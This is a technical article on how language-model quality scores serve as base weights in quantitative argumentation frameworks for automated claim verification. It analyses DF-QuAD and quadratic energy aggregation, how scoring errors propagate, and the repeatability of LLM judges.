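# Language-Model Quality Scores as Weights for Evidence in Automated Claim Verification

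## How a model's scores come to weigh evidence

Automated claim verification is the use of software to decide whether a claim is true or false. One way to do this is to ask a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, for a verdict. The model will usually explain its answer on request, but nothing guarantees that the explanation reflects the computation that produced the answer. Several systems built since 2024 therefore have a language model write short arguments for and against the claim. A language model, sometimes the same one, then rates each argument with a number, and a fixed formula turns the numbers into a verdict. Anyone can check the formula's arithmetic, but the numbers are harder to check because each is a model's judgement of an argument.

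In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) introduced one such system, ArgLLM, and illustrated it with the claim "Kepler's works were once banned in Spain", adapted from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that test whether models repeat common misconceptions. Direct questioning returned "False", and so did chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. ArgLLM, running on the open model Mixtral, instead produced one argument for the claim and one against it. The supporting argument, that Kepler's works were once controversial, received a score of 0.85. The attacking argument began "Without access to precise historical records", which sounds more like an admission of ignorance than evidence against a ban, and received 0.70. The formula gave the claim a score of 0.75,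 which is above 0.5, so the verdict was "True". Freedman and colleagues do not state whether the claim is true, so the example shows how the mechanism works but is not evidence of its accuracy.

The two arguments added only about 0.05 to reach that 0.75. Under DF-QuAD, the formula that ArgLLM uses, a lead of 0.15 for the supporting side would raise a claim from a neutral starting score of 0.5 to only 0.575. To finish at 0.75, the claim must have started near 0.7, so the model's score already favoured "true" before the formula included the arguments.

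*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) abstracts a four-stage workflow from existing systems of this kind, and ArgLLM fits it closely. In the first stage, which builds the arguments, ArgLLM prompts a model for one short argument supporting the claim and one attacking it. The model may answer "N/A" if it finds no convincing argument. ArgLLM can stop there or ask for one argument supporting and one attacking each of those two, for a total of six.

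Next, each argument gets a base score, a number from 0 to 1 that serves as its weight before its own supporters and attackers are counted. The claim, at the top of the structure, also needs a base score. Designers either fix it at 0.5, so that the result depends only on the arguments, or have a model estimate it. The claim and its arguments, with their base scores and the support and attack links between them, form an argument graph called a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF). It is "quantitative" because it uses numbers and "bipolar" because a link can either support or attack.

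In the third stage, the formula computes a final strength for every item in the graph. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) explains in general terms that an argument's strength starts at its base score, and that supporters then push it towards 1 and attackers towards 0, each according to its own strength. An attacker that is itself strongly attacked therefore weakens the claim less. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026) defines 0 as total rejection of an argument, 1 as total acceptance, and the values between as degrees of acceptance. This definition does not make the number a probability, although ArgLLM displays it as a percentage of "confidence".

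A threshold then converts the claim's final strength into a verdict. ArgLLM labels a claim true if its strength is above 0.5 and false otherwise. Freedman and colleagues chose 0.5 because it suited the task and did not tune it. Other designs, such as the system in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026), use the final strength to classify a claim as true, false or uncertain.

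### Where the number comes from

The theory of argument graphs leaves the second stage open. Akhtar and Freeman (2026) point out in *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* that the framework fixes the range of a base score but not its value, which an assessor has to supply before any computation can start. In the systems discussed here, the assessor is a language model, which we call the "scorer" whether or not it also wrote the arguments.

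ArgLLM's scoring prompt gives the model the role of an analyst and shows it an argument and the statement it supports or attacks. The model must give its confidence, from 0% to 100%, that the argument makes "a compelling case" for or against the statement. It should consider how well the argument supports or refutes the statement and the argument's "correctness, accuracy and truthfulness". The ends of the scale are instead defined by validity, with 0% for a definitely invalid argument and 100% for a definitely valid one. The model writes its answer on a line headed "Likelihood".

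A single score has to reflect both an argument's relevance and its likely truth, so it can hide the difference between them. Take two invented arguments that Spain banned Kepler's works. "Kepler was born in 1571" is true but irrelevant. "A royal decree of 1620 outlawed all his books in Spain" would settle the question if such a decree had existed. A scorer might give both arguments 0.30, the first for irrelevance and the second for doubtful truth, and the formula would treat them identically. The prompt also includes instructions to give well-calibrated estimates and to feel free to "err on the side of caution" with moderate figures. These instructions can conflict, because a moderate score for strong evidence is cautious but poorly calibrated.

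To choose this wording, Freedman and colleagues wrote three scoring prompts, tested them with two models on 200 claims from each of two datasets, and kept the combination of prompts that gave the most accurate verdicts on average. One rejected prompt requested a "certainty score" that reflected clarity, logical coherence and the amount of evidence. Another requested a "quality score" for factuality, relevance and effectiveness. Certainty, quality and likelihood are different properties, and selecting prompts by the accuracy of the verdicts does little to show what the resulting score measures.

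The claim's own score needs a separate prompt because a claim has no further statement to support or attack. In this prompt, the model rates its confidence that the claim is correct, accurate and truthful. Freedman and colleagues use almost the same prompt as a baseline, in which the model rates the claim without any arguments. A system that estimates the claim's own score therefore feeds the model's direct rating of the claim into the formula along with the arguments. The Kepler claim got its starting score of about 0.7 this way.

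MArgE, a later system by Ng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), derives its scores from verbal labels. Three small open models write the arguments, up to three each for the claim, and an outside model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, rates them. GPT-4o mini is given the claim and one argument, and assesses how directly the argument addresses the claim, whether it has a factual basis, and whether ambiguity or overgeneralisation weakens it. It then picks one of seven labels for the argument's persuasiveness, and a fixed table converts that label into a base score. When the system also estimates the claim's own score, GPT-4o mini chooses from five truthfulness labels, which have a separate conversion to scores.

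| Score | Label for an argument | Label for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | certain | true |
| 0.80 | almost certain | |
| 0.75 | | probably true |
| 0.65 | quite certain | |
| 0.50 | moderately certain | uncertain |
| 0.35 | slightly certain | |
| 0.25 | | probably false |
| 0.20 | almost uncertain | |
| 0.05 | uncertain | false |

Labels remove the need to distinguish between scores such as 0.83 and 0.86, but the model's labels supply only an order. The designers chose the even steps of 0.15 between the argument labels, and that choice can decide a verdict. Suppose a claim starts at 0.5, with one supporter rated "almost certain" (0.80) and two attackers rated "moderately certain" (0.50 each). DF-QuAD combines the attackers into an attack of 0.75, so the claim ends just above 0.5 and comes out true. If "moderately certain" stood for 0.60 instead, all seven labels would stay in the same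 order, but the combined attack would rise to 0.84 and the claim would come out false, even though the model had assigned the same labels.

The label "uncertain" poses a further risk because the table assigns it 0.50, the neutral point, for a claim but 0.05 for an argument. A scorer that labels an argument "uncertain" because it cannot determine whether the argument is sound in effect rejects it, since a score of 0.05 nearly removes the argument from the graph.

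Other designers split the judgement into separate scores. *ARGORA* (2026) describes a system in which several models discuss a question and the base score is the plain average of scores on three criteria. This makes the mixture explicit, though weighting the criteria equally is also a design choice. Han and colleagues score an argument's validity separately from the validity of its link to the statement above it, and use the second score as a weight on the link. The nonexistent decree would then lose force through its own score and the irrelevant birth date through the weight on its link, so a reader could see which fault the scorer had found. Some base scores are fixed in advance. In the software that Akhtar and Freeman describe, any argument that a human reviewer adds starts with a score of 0.85, whatever it contains.

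### Reasons for the design

The main attraction is that people can inspect how the system reached its verdict. Freedman and colleagues contrast this with chain-of-thought prompting, where the written steps may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. ArgLLM calculates the final strength from the arguments, the links and the scores, so the graph accurately shows how the system got from the scores to the verdict. Ng and colleagues add that scoring can neutralise fabrications. In their worked example, a claim about Americans going to college, the outside model scored two dubious arguments at 0.05 each. The claim's final strength was 0.837, so the system correctly judged it true, whereas GPT-4o mini had called it false when reasoning step by step.

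However, the account has a gap at the second stage. ArgLLM's scorer returns only a percentage, and MArgE's prompt tells the scorer not to explain its answer. A reader of the graph can see that an argument weighed 0.85 and trace its effect on the result, but the reason for that weight is as hidden as the reasoning behind a direct answer.

A user can change a score that looks wrong. This makes the system contestable, meaning that a person can dispute one step of the reasoning and see how the verdict changes. Freedman and colleagues show a case from StrategyClaim, a dataset of claims that take several steps of reasoning to check. ArgLLM had wrongly called a claim false, largely because of an attacking argument with a base score of 0.9. A user who spotted the fallacy in that argument could lower its score to 0.5, which changed the verdict to true, the correct answer. In another example, adding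 a supporting argument had the same effect. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a web tool for making these changes. Each argument has a slider for its base score and buttons for adding supporters or attackers, and the tool recomputes the claim's strength after each change. The graphs it generates are limited to two layers of arguments to avoid overloading the user.

Freedman and colleagues also prove that raising the base score of an argument on the claim's side never lowers the claim's final strength, and that raising the base score of an argument on the other side never increases it. (An attacker of an attacker counts as being on the claim's side.) Under DF-QuAD, the final strength may not change at all. Still, a user who corrects a chatbot in conversation has no guarantee even about the direction of the effect.

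If a user can correct a verdict by lowering one score from 0.9 to 0.5, a scoring error of the same size can make a correct verdict wrong. Contestability helps when someone reads the graph and knows enough to object, but an automated system may process many claims that nobody looks at.

The usual reason for having a model score arguments is that human scoring takes too much effort. ARGORA grants that human scores would be preferable but calls them impractical for an automated system at its scale. Freedman and colleagues likewise note that earlier research on argument quality relied on people to rate arguments or compare them in pairs, and that such data take a lot of effort to produce.

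Using an outside model serves a different purpose. In the original ArgLLM, the model that writes an argument also scores it. Ng and colleagues moved the scoring to a separate model to draw on more varied sources of information and so reduce systematic bias. Concern about bias in self-scoring is reasonable, but recent work suggests that models may favour their own text less than earlier studies reported. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) describes a control that replaces the judging model's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. Any preference that remains after the swap cannot be self-preference. In reruns of four well-known studies, the judging model's uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

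*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports a related result for ten models, which rated sets of story constraints that carried no trace of writing style. Self-preference disappeared when the models were not told whose selection they were rating. When selections were labelled, the models gave higher scores to those labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another's, regardless of who had made them. Hiding the author might therefore help as much as changing the scorer. MArgE's outside model is also stronger than the three that write the arguments, so any benefit may come from its better knowledge rather than its independence.

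### Repeatability, validity and calibration

Whether such scores should be used in the formula depends on several properties that are easy to confuse. One is repeatability, which is how closely a scorer's ratings match when it rates the same item again. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) takes the equivalent idea, test-retest reliability, from the social sciences. A language model won't necessarily repeat its scores exactly. ArgLLM runs its models at a temperature of 0.7, which leaves some randomness in the choice of each word, so the same argument can receive 0.85 on one run and a different score on the next.

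A score is valid if it measures what its users intend it to measure. The same work lists several kinds of evidence for validity, two of which are important here. A score has convergent validity if it correlates with other measurements of the same thing, such as people's ratings of the same arguments. It has predictive validity if it predicts something observable that ought to depend on it, which for a verification system is most obviously whether the claim is true.

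A scorer is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 80% of the items it rates at 0.8 should be correct. This is straightforward to check for claims with known answers. It is less clear what to count for arguments, because "compelling" is not an event that either happens or fails to happen. ArgLLM still prompts the model for well-calibrated numbers. Akhtar and Freeman are more guarded about the strengths their own formula computes, calling them comparison scores and "not calibrated probabilities".

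A scorer can have one of these properties and lack another. Suppose ten arguments each rest on a single fact that someone can look up, and the fact is right in eight of them. A scorer that always gives all ten 0.80 is perfectly repeatable, and it is perfectly calibrated because 80% of the arguments are right. But it cannot tell a right argument from a wrong one, so it does not measure argument quality. In a graph with one supporter and one attacker, their equal scores would cancel, and the claim's own score would determine the verdict.

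A scorer could give 0.99 to the eight right arguments and 0.90 to the two wrong ones. It would rank every right argument above every wrong one but be badly calibrated, because none of the arguments it rated at 0.90 is right. The formula uses the scores themselves, not just their order, so both wrong arguments would enter the graph at almost full weight.

Measurements of real models also show a gap between repeatability and validity. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models used as judges of text keep their verdict when an edit leaves the relevant quality unchanged, and whether they change it when a small edit alters that quality. Judges that scored 0.945 on the first test scored only 0.319 on the second. The first test measures something somewhat broader than repeatability, since the text does change, but the results still show that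 a scorer can be consistent because it fails to detect changes.

Even a valid measure of argument quality might do little for verification. People can argue well for false claims, and a true claim may get a weak defence, particularly when the system asks for one argument on each side regardless of the evidence. Freedman and colleagues chose to judge the scores by whether they help separate true claims from false ones, rather than by whether they track argument quality. They reason that ratings of arguments are subjective and that people would probably disagree widely about any single argument, so it may be better to use the scores in claim verification and see afterwards whether they were suitable. This is a fair test of the whole system but a weaker test of the argument scores, because a correct verdict may not depend on them. The Kepler claim, for example, started near 0.7, which was over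 the threshold before either argument was counted.

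## What the aggregation formula does with a wrong score

When the aggregation formula computes the verdict, it may enlarge, shrink or cancel the error in a wrong score, depending on the other scores in the graph.

DF-QuAD, the formula used in ArgLLM, MArgE and the system in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, is older than all three. Rago, Toni and colleagues (2016), in *Discontinuity-Free Decision Support with Quantitative Argumentation Debates*, designed it for debates about engineering designs and for e-democracy. Under its predecessor, QuAD, a score could jump when a side gained its first argument. In one of their examples, about ventilating a dining room, the option of letting users control the ventilation scored 0.95 before the objection that careless users could cause losses was added. The objection was weak (its score works out at 0.2), but it lowered the option's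 score to 0.675 under QuAD, compared with 0.85 under DF-QuAD.

Rago and colleagues list the behaviour they wanted and obtained: an added attacker never raises a strength, an argument's effect shrinks smoothly to nothing as its strength approaches 0, and equal attack and support leave an item at its base score. These requirements specify how the result should respond to the scores, but none concerns whether the claims that end up strong are more often true.

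### The formula in full

DF-QuAD first combines the arguments on each side. If the supporters have strengths s₁, s₂, … sₙ, then

support = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − sₙ)

and the same rule gives the attack from the attackers' strengths. A side without arguments counts as 0. Put another way, each further argument closes a share of the remaining gap to 1, and its strength is that share. An argument of 0.50 brings an empty side to 0.50, a second brings it to 0.75 and a third to 0.875.

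The second step moves the claim away from its own score, v, in proportion to the difference between the sides:

- if support is at least as large as attack, final strength = v + (1 − v)(support − attack)
- if attack is larger, final strength = v − v(attack − support)

In a deeper graph, the calculation starts with the outermost arguments and works inwards, so when an argument has its own supporters or attackers, its final strength replaces its base score.

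### One argument on each side

With the claim's own score at 0.5, both cases of the second step reduce to the same line, as Rago, Čyras and Toni prove in *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation*. For one supporter with score s and one attacker with score a,

final strength = 0.5 + (s − a)/2

The claim is therefore judged true whenever s is larger than a. Scores of 0.51 and 0.50 give the same verdict as scores of 0.99 and 0.01, though the final strengths are far apart. A scorer that rates everything 0.10 too high doesn't change the result, because the excess appears in both terms and cancels, provided neither score is cut off at the top of the scale. Any other distortion that keeps the two arguments in the right order also leaves the verdict unchanged.

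In its simplest setting, ArgLLM only needs a scorer that ranks two arguments correctly, so poor calibration does not reduce its accuracy. Errors in the two scores matter only if they differ by more than the gap between the scores, which is 0.15 for the Kepler arguments, scored at 0.85 and 0.70.

Equal scores leave the claim at exactly 0.5. ArgLLM labels such a claim false because its threshold is strict, while MArgE labels it true because Ng and colleagues accept 0.5 or more. If a scorer favours a few round numbers, as the next section examines, the rule for ties may decide many verdicts.

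### Several arguments on a side

The cancellation fails when one side has more arguments than the other. Suppose a claim in MArgE has its own score fixed at 0.5, one supporter with the top label (0.95) and three attackers with the middle label (0.50 each). The attack is 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875, so the final strength is 0.5 + (0.95 − 0.875)/2 = 0.5375 and the verdict is true. If the scorer rates each attacker one label higher, at 0.65, the attack becomes 1 − 0.35³ = 0.957. The final strength then drops to about 0.496 and the verdict is false, even though the supporter still has by far the highest score in the graph.

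The generous scorer might well have raised the supporter too, but MArgE has no label above 0.95. The problem also occurs below that ceiling. Three attackers at 0.20 combine to an attack of 0.488, so with a supporter at 0.50 the claim is narrowly true, at 0.506. If the scorer raises all four arguments by one label, the supporter has 0.65 and the attackers have 0.35 each, which combine to 0.725. The claim is now false, at 0.462, although the gaps between the scores are the same. Only the scorer's severity, its steady tendency to rate high or low, has changed.

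*Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation (Technical Report)* (Potyka, 2018) gives the derivative that explains this. When one score on a side changes slightly, the side's combined strength changes by that amount multiplied by (1 − score) for every other argument on the same side. With three attackers at 0.20 and a lone supporter, the same small rise in every score increases the strength of the attack 3 × 0.8² = 1.92 times as much as that of the support. With three attackers at 0.50, the factor is 0.75, so lenient scoring favours the supporter until its score reaches the maximum. Which side lenient scoring favours therefore depends on the scores, and no fixed correction would suit every graph.

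The same derivative explains saturation. An error of 0.10 in the score of a lone attacker changes the attack by 0.10. If there are two other attackers at 0.80, the same error changes the attack by 0.10 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.004. This limits the effect of a single bad score, but it also hides real differences in quality. Three supporters at 0.95 combine to 0.9999 and three attackers at 0.65 combine to 0.957, so a claim with much better support finishes at only 0.52. With one supporter at 0.95 and one attacker at 0.65, it would finish at 0.65.

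One argument with a strength of exactly 1 brings its side to 1, so the other arguments on that side make no difference, as Rago, Čyras and Toni also prove. In *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework*, Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026) object that two attackers and one supporter, all at full strength, therefore cancel out, and the claim returns to its own score as if there were no arguments. MArgE cannot reach full strength from its labels, which stop at 0.95, but ArgLLM's scorer can return 100%.

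*A Methodology for Incompleteness-Tolerant and Modular Gradual Semantics for Argumentative Statement Graphs* (2024), however, credits saturation with sensible behaviour at the extremes for one type of graph, in which several premises must hold together. Arguments about a factual claim are usually more like separate items of evidence, and they often overlap.

### Duplicate arguments

DF-QuAD cannot detect that two arguments make the same point. Two copies of an argument with a score of 0.70 have a combined strength of 1 − 0.3² = 0.91, and three copies have 0.973. Suppose a claim has one supporter at 0.70 and one attacker at 0.80. The claim scores 0.45, so the verdict is false. If a second model rephrases the supporting argument, the score rises to 0.555 and the verdict changes to true, even though there is no new evidence.

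Systems that collect arguments from several models are especially exposed to this. *ARGORA* describes a filter for near-duplicate arguments, on the grounds that they often saturate the strengths. The filter drops a candidate if its meaning is too similar to that of statements one level up, or to that of a candidate already accepted under the same parent. If that would leave no arguments, it keeps the least similar one. Ng and colleagues tried a comparable step in MArgE, merging arguments from different models when their similarity passed a threshold. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.82 percentage points compared with keeping every argument.

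That is a small loss, and Ng and colleagues see no obvious difference between the two options. But if duplicates were pure noise, merging them should have improved the results. One possible reason it didn't is that merging discards some information, namely that three models independently produced the same point. Another is that similar wording is a poor guide to whether arguments rest on the same evidence. "The Inquisition listed his books" and "Spanish readers could not legally own his works" look like different arguments, but both could rest on one mistaken belief about a ban.

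### How the claim's own score limits the arguments

So far the claim has started at 0.5. When a model estimates the claim's own score, the order of the two sides is no longer enough, because the difference between them also has to overcome the head start. For a claim whose own score v is above 0.5, the final strength falls below 0.5 only if

attack − support > 1 − 1/(2v)

To reverse the verdict on a claim that starts at MArgE's "probably true" (0.75), the attack must exceed the support by more than 0.33, or by more than 0.47 if the claim starts at "true" (0.95). The attack cannot be larger than 1, so it cannot reverse the verdict on a claim that starts at 0.95 and has support of 0.53 or more. A single supporter labeled "quite certain" (0.65) provides enough support, even against nine attackers with scores of 1. The same limits apply to a claim that starts at 0.25 or 0.05, except that the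 support must exceed the attack.

Saturation matters more here than it did at 0.5. Three weak supporters at 0.35 each combine to 0.725, so the attackers can lead by at most 0.275. If the claim started at 0.75, no amount of attacking evidence could change the verdict to false.

The Kepler example is such a case. The claim started at about 0.7, so the attacking argument had to outscore the supporting one by 0.29 to change the verdict. The supporting argument scored 0.85, so no score for the attacking argument could have done that. Even a score of 1 would have left the claim at about 0.60, which still counts as "true".

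Errors in the claim's own score also affect the result more directly, so letting the model rate the claim makes that score the most important in the graph. The formula multiplies such an error by one minus the gap between the sides, so almost all of it reaches the result when the sides are nearly level. In the Kepler graph, an error of 0.10 in the claim's own score would move the result by 0.085, while the same error in the supporting argument's score would move it by about 0.03.

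### A different formula for the same scores

A formula that adds would avoid the problem if DF-QuAD's multiplication were the cause. The usual alternative is Potyka's quadratic energy model, which sums the supporters' strengths and subtracts the attackers' to get the energy, E. It then computes a pull, E²/(1 + E²), which lies between 0 and 1. The final strength is v + (1 − v) × pull if E is positive and v − v × pull if it is negative.

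*Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) compares the formal properties of the two. Only the quadratic energy model is strictly monotonic, so strengthening a supporter always changes the claim's strength. The model therefore avoids saturation at full strength. But it counts duplicates in full, so two copies of a 0.70 argument contribute 1.40, and ten contribute 7.

Squaring also shrinks the effect of small differences between scores. With a claim at 0.5, a supporter at 0.85 and an attacker at 0.70 give 0.575 under DF-QuAD and 0.511 under the quadratic energy model. In a graph of this shape, the two formulas always give the same verdict, because both put the claim above 0.5 exactly when the supporter has the higher score. Freedman and colleagues ran ArgLLM with both formulas, and in this setting the accuracies match to the second decimal for all 22 combinations of model and dataset. That match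 follows from the algebra, so it isn't evidence that the choice of formula is unimportant.

The formulas can disagree when one side has more arguments than the other. The earlier claim with one supporter at 0.95 and three attackers at 0.50 was true under DF-QuAD. Under the quadratic energy model, its energy is 0.95 − 1.50 = −0.55, which gives it a strength of 0.38 and makes it false. The results differ for the same scores because the formulas weigh one strong argument against several middling ones differently.

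In ArgLLM's other settings the disagreements roughly balance. Freedman and colleagues describe the quadratic energy model as slightly worse, but no accuracy in their comparison differs by more than 0.05, and where the formulas can differ at all, the average gap is about 0.003 in favour of the quadratic energy model. MArgE gives a less even picture. Ng and colleagues found the formulas within 0.014 of each other when the claim's own score was fixed at 0.5. When GPT-4o mini estimated it, DF-QuAD was clearly better:

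| Dataset and depth of graph | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulClaim, one layer | 0.820 | 0.764 |
| TruthfulClaim, two layers | 0.820 | 0.764 |
| StrategyClaim, one layer | 0.796 | 0.768 |
| StrategyClaim, two layers | 0.824 | 0.766 |

The limits in the previous subsection may explain this result. Under the quadratic energy model, a claim that starts at 0.95 becomes false once the attackers' total exceeds the supporters' by 0.95. A single attacker is very unlikely to produce that lead, but MArgE collects up to nine arguments per claim. Three attackers and one supporter, each scored 0.65, give the attackers a lead of 1.30. The claim then falls to 0.35, whereas under DF-QuAD it falls only to 0.66. Arguments from three small models therefore reverse the stronger model's rating of the claim much more often under the quadratic energy model. Ng and colleagues do not test this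 explanation, but if it is right, DF-QuAD did better because it limited the influence of the arguments, which is an odd reason to prefer a formula for combining them.

Alfano and colleagues object to addition for a different reason. Suppose a claim with an own score of 1 has two full-strength attackers and no supporters. The quadratic energy model gives it 0.2. Adding a hundred full-strength arguments to each side leaves the score at 0.2, although 102 against 100 is close to an even split. They propose formulas that divide the difference between the two sides by the amount of argument present. Under these formulas, the claim's score recovers to 0.75 or 0.90, depending on the version, with five extra arguments on each side.

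*ARGORA* reports a wider trial on seven benchmarks where the system chooses between competing answers. DF-QuAD was the best formula on three. On the other four, the best alternative beat it by 0.002 to 0.03. The largest gain, equal to about six questions, came from the quadratic energy model on a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. These gains are an upper limit because the best formula for each benchmark was chosen after the correct answers were known.

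### What weight an argument deserves

These formulas differ in how they trade a strong argument against weaker ones, and their designers chose the rates for their formal behaviour. Probability theory offers an outside standard. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a claim is true, after someone has seen a piece of evidence, are the earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = (probability of seeing this evidence if the claim is true) / (probability of seeing it if the claim is false)

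A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so an argument that would look equally good whether the claim was true or false should get no weight, however well written it is.

When a system requests arguments for both sides, a fluent model can nearly always produce a supporting one, so its existence is almost uninformative. Its score could still be informative if good supporting arguments are easier to find for true claims. How informative depends on how often true and false claims receive a given score, and the scorer does not have those frequencies. Suppose a supporting argument receives 0.85 for 60% of true claims and 50% of false ones. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, so a claim that began at even odds should rise to a probability of 0.545. DF-QuAD would raise it to 0.925 if this were the only argument.

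One existing formula does use odds. Alfano and colleagues describe a proposal by Potyka, modelled on neural networks, that takes the logarithm of the odds given by the claim's own score, adds the supporters' strengths and subtracts the attackers'. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying odds, so the structure matches Bayes' rule, but the formula adds raw strengths where Bayes' rule adds the logarithms of likelihood ratios. Alfano and colleagues object that a claim with an own score of 1 can never lose strength under this formula. Bayes' rule also never lowers a probability that starts at 1, so perhaps no scorer should be allowed to give that score.

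Theorists worked out the best weights for voters decades ago. Suppose several people vote on a yes-or-no question, and each is right with a known probability p. A voter is p/(1 − p) times as likely to vote "yes" when the right answer is yes as when it is no. *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) showed that the best rule gives each voter a weight proportional to the logarithm of this likelihood ratio, log(p/(1 − p)), and chooses the side with more total weight. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy* (Shapley and Grofman) proves the same result. A voter with p = 0.5 gets no weight, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight. According to *The Significance of Independent Decisions in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, the result requires that the voters' abilities are known, that they want the same thing and vote independently,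 and that the two alternatives are equally likely beforehand and equally bad to get wrong.

If three sources have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, their weights, in natural logarithms, are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. The first outweighs the other two together, so the best rule follows the first source and is right 90% of the time. With equal votes, the majority is right if the strong source and at least one weak source are right, or if only the two weak sources are right. The probability of this is 0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.792. If a mistaken assessor gives one of the weak sources the dominant weight, accuracy falls to 0.60. A system with a poor scorer might therefore do better to ignore its scores and weight the sources equally.

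Errors in the weights reduce accuracy only if they change which combinations of sources can win the vote. If an assessor estimated the strong source's accuracy at only 0.70, its weight would be 0.85, still more than the other two sources' combined 0.81, and no accuracy would be lost. An estimate of 0.69 would lower the weight to 0.80, so the other two could outvote the strong source, and accuracy would fall by almost 11 percentage points. If the sources' true accuracies were 0.65, 0.60 and 0.60, an equal vote would be the best rule, so perfect scores would add nothing. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* covers the whole range of rules, from simple majority to following a single expert.

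When the claim's own score is 0.5, DF-QuAD also amounts to a weighted vote. Its verdict is true if the product of (1 − score) over the supporters is smaller than the product over the attackers. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so each argument has the weight −log(1 − score). Under the quadratic energy model, the weight is the score itself. The table compares both weights with that of an independent voter whose accuracy equals the score, using the scores in MArgE's label table.

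| Score | DF-QuAD weight | Quadratic energy weight | Independent voter's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3.00 | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| 0.80 | 1.61 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 0.65 | 1.05 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.35 | −0.62 |
| 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.20 | −1.39 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −2.94 |

Only the proportions within a column matter. For strong arguments, DF-QuAD's weights are close to the voter's, and much closer than those of the quadratic energy model, which gives a 0.95 argument less weight than two 0.50 arguments. DF-QuAD gives too much weight to weaker arguments. Five arguments at 0.50 outweigh one at 0.95, although five votes that are each right half the time would carry no information.

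The comparison assumes that a score of 0.80 means "an argument like this points to the right verdict 80% of the time", but no scoring prompt specifies that meaning. If a scorer instead uses 0.50 for a fairly good argument and 0.20 for a poor but relevant one, it seems sensible that DF-QuAD never counts a weak supporter against the claim. Data on claims with known answers are needed to determine how much evidence a given score represents.

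### Random and shared error

Whether extra ratings or extra arguments can correct a wrong score depends on how much the errors have in common. Random error, some of which comes from ArgLLM's temperature setting, varies independently from one rating to the next, so averaging reduces it. The standard deviation of an average of n ratings is that of a single rating divided by the square root of n. Suppose each score has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the supporting argument should score 0.15 higher than the attacking one. A single rating of each argument will reverse their order about 14% of the time, and averaging four ratings of each reduces that to below 2%.

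Averaging does not remove errors that ratings share. If a model treats a popular myth as true, it will probably overrate the argument for the myth on every run, and the average of a hundred runs will be stable but still too high. If each rating's error has a standard deviation of 0.10 and any two errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging cannot reduce the standard deviation below about 0.071, however many ratings there are.

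A shared scoring error is harmless when each side has one argument and both scores shift by the same amount in the same direction, because the shifts cancel. A myth that the scorer believes shifts the scores in opposite directions. Suppose an attacking argument should score 0.60 and a supporting argument 0.40, but the false belief moves each score by 0.15 in the claim's favour. The supporting argument then leads by 0.55 to 0.45, and the false claim passes. If the system writes three supporting arguments from the same belief and the scorer gives each 0.80, DF-QuAD combines them into 0.992, so the added arguments make the mistake look better established.

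The voting model shows the size of the overconfidence. When three sources with accuracies of 0.6 all agree, they justify a probability of 0.77 if they are independent, but only 0.60, the accuracy of any one of them, if they merely repeat one another. The log-odds weights are correct only for independent sources, and Shapley and Grofman also examine how dependence between voters changes the best rule. Adding scorers from other companies helps to the extent that their mistakes differ, which has to be measured and is discussed later with the tests of style, author and wording.

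All these results take the size of the error as given. A lead of 0.15 survives an error of 0.05 but not one of 0.20, and the algebra does not establish which size is typical of a language model, or how much of the error would recur if the same model rated the same argument again.

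## Repeated scoring and use of the scale

Five recent experiments measured random error by having a model rate the same item several times with the same prompt. The items were summaries, essays, chatbot answers and similar text. None were arguments, so the figures apply to ArgLLM or MArgE only if rating an argument is a similar task.

### Agreement between runs

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, tested three open models as judges: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The material came from SummaC, a benchmark with 5,212 test summaries. Each model labelled every summary as consistent or inconsistent with its source, three times over, at a temperature of 0.6. The measure of agreement was Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

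alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (expected disagreement)

The observed disagreement is between ratings of the same item, while the expected disagreement is between ratings drawn at random from all items. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and researchers commonly look for at least 0.8. Correcting for chance matters most when one answer dominates. If a judge picks "consistent" at random 95% of the time, two runs will match on 90.5% of the summaries (0.95² + 0.05²), so a match rate of 90% gives an alpha slightly below 0.

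On SummaC, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for the DeepSeek model and 0.79 for Qwen3. For a judge that used both labels equally often, those values would mean that two runs disagree on about 34%, 19% and 11% of the summaries. Agreement was lower when the same models chose the better of two chatbot conversations or declared a tie, with alpha between 0.27 and 0.56 on 761 pairs from the MT-Bench benchmark. Even Qwen3, the most consistent of the three, gave the same answer on all three runs for only 61.3% of the pairs. Adding worked examples or a request for step-by-step reasoning to the prompt barely changed agreement on SummaC.

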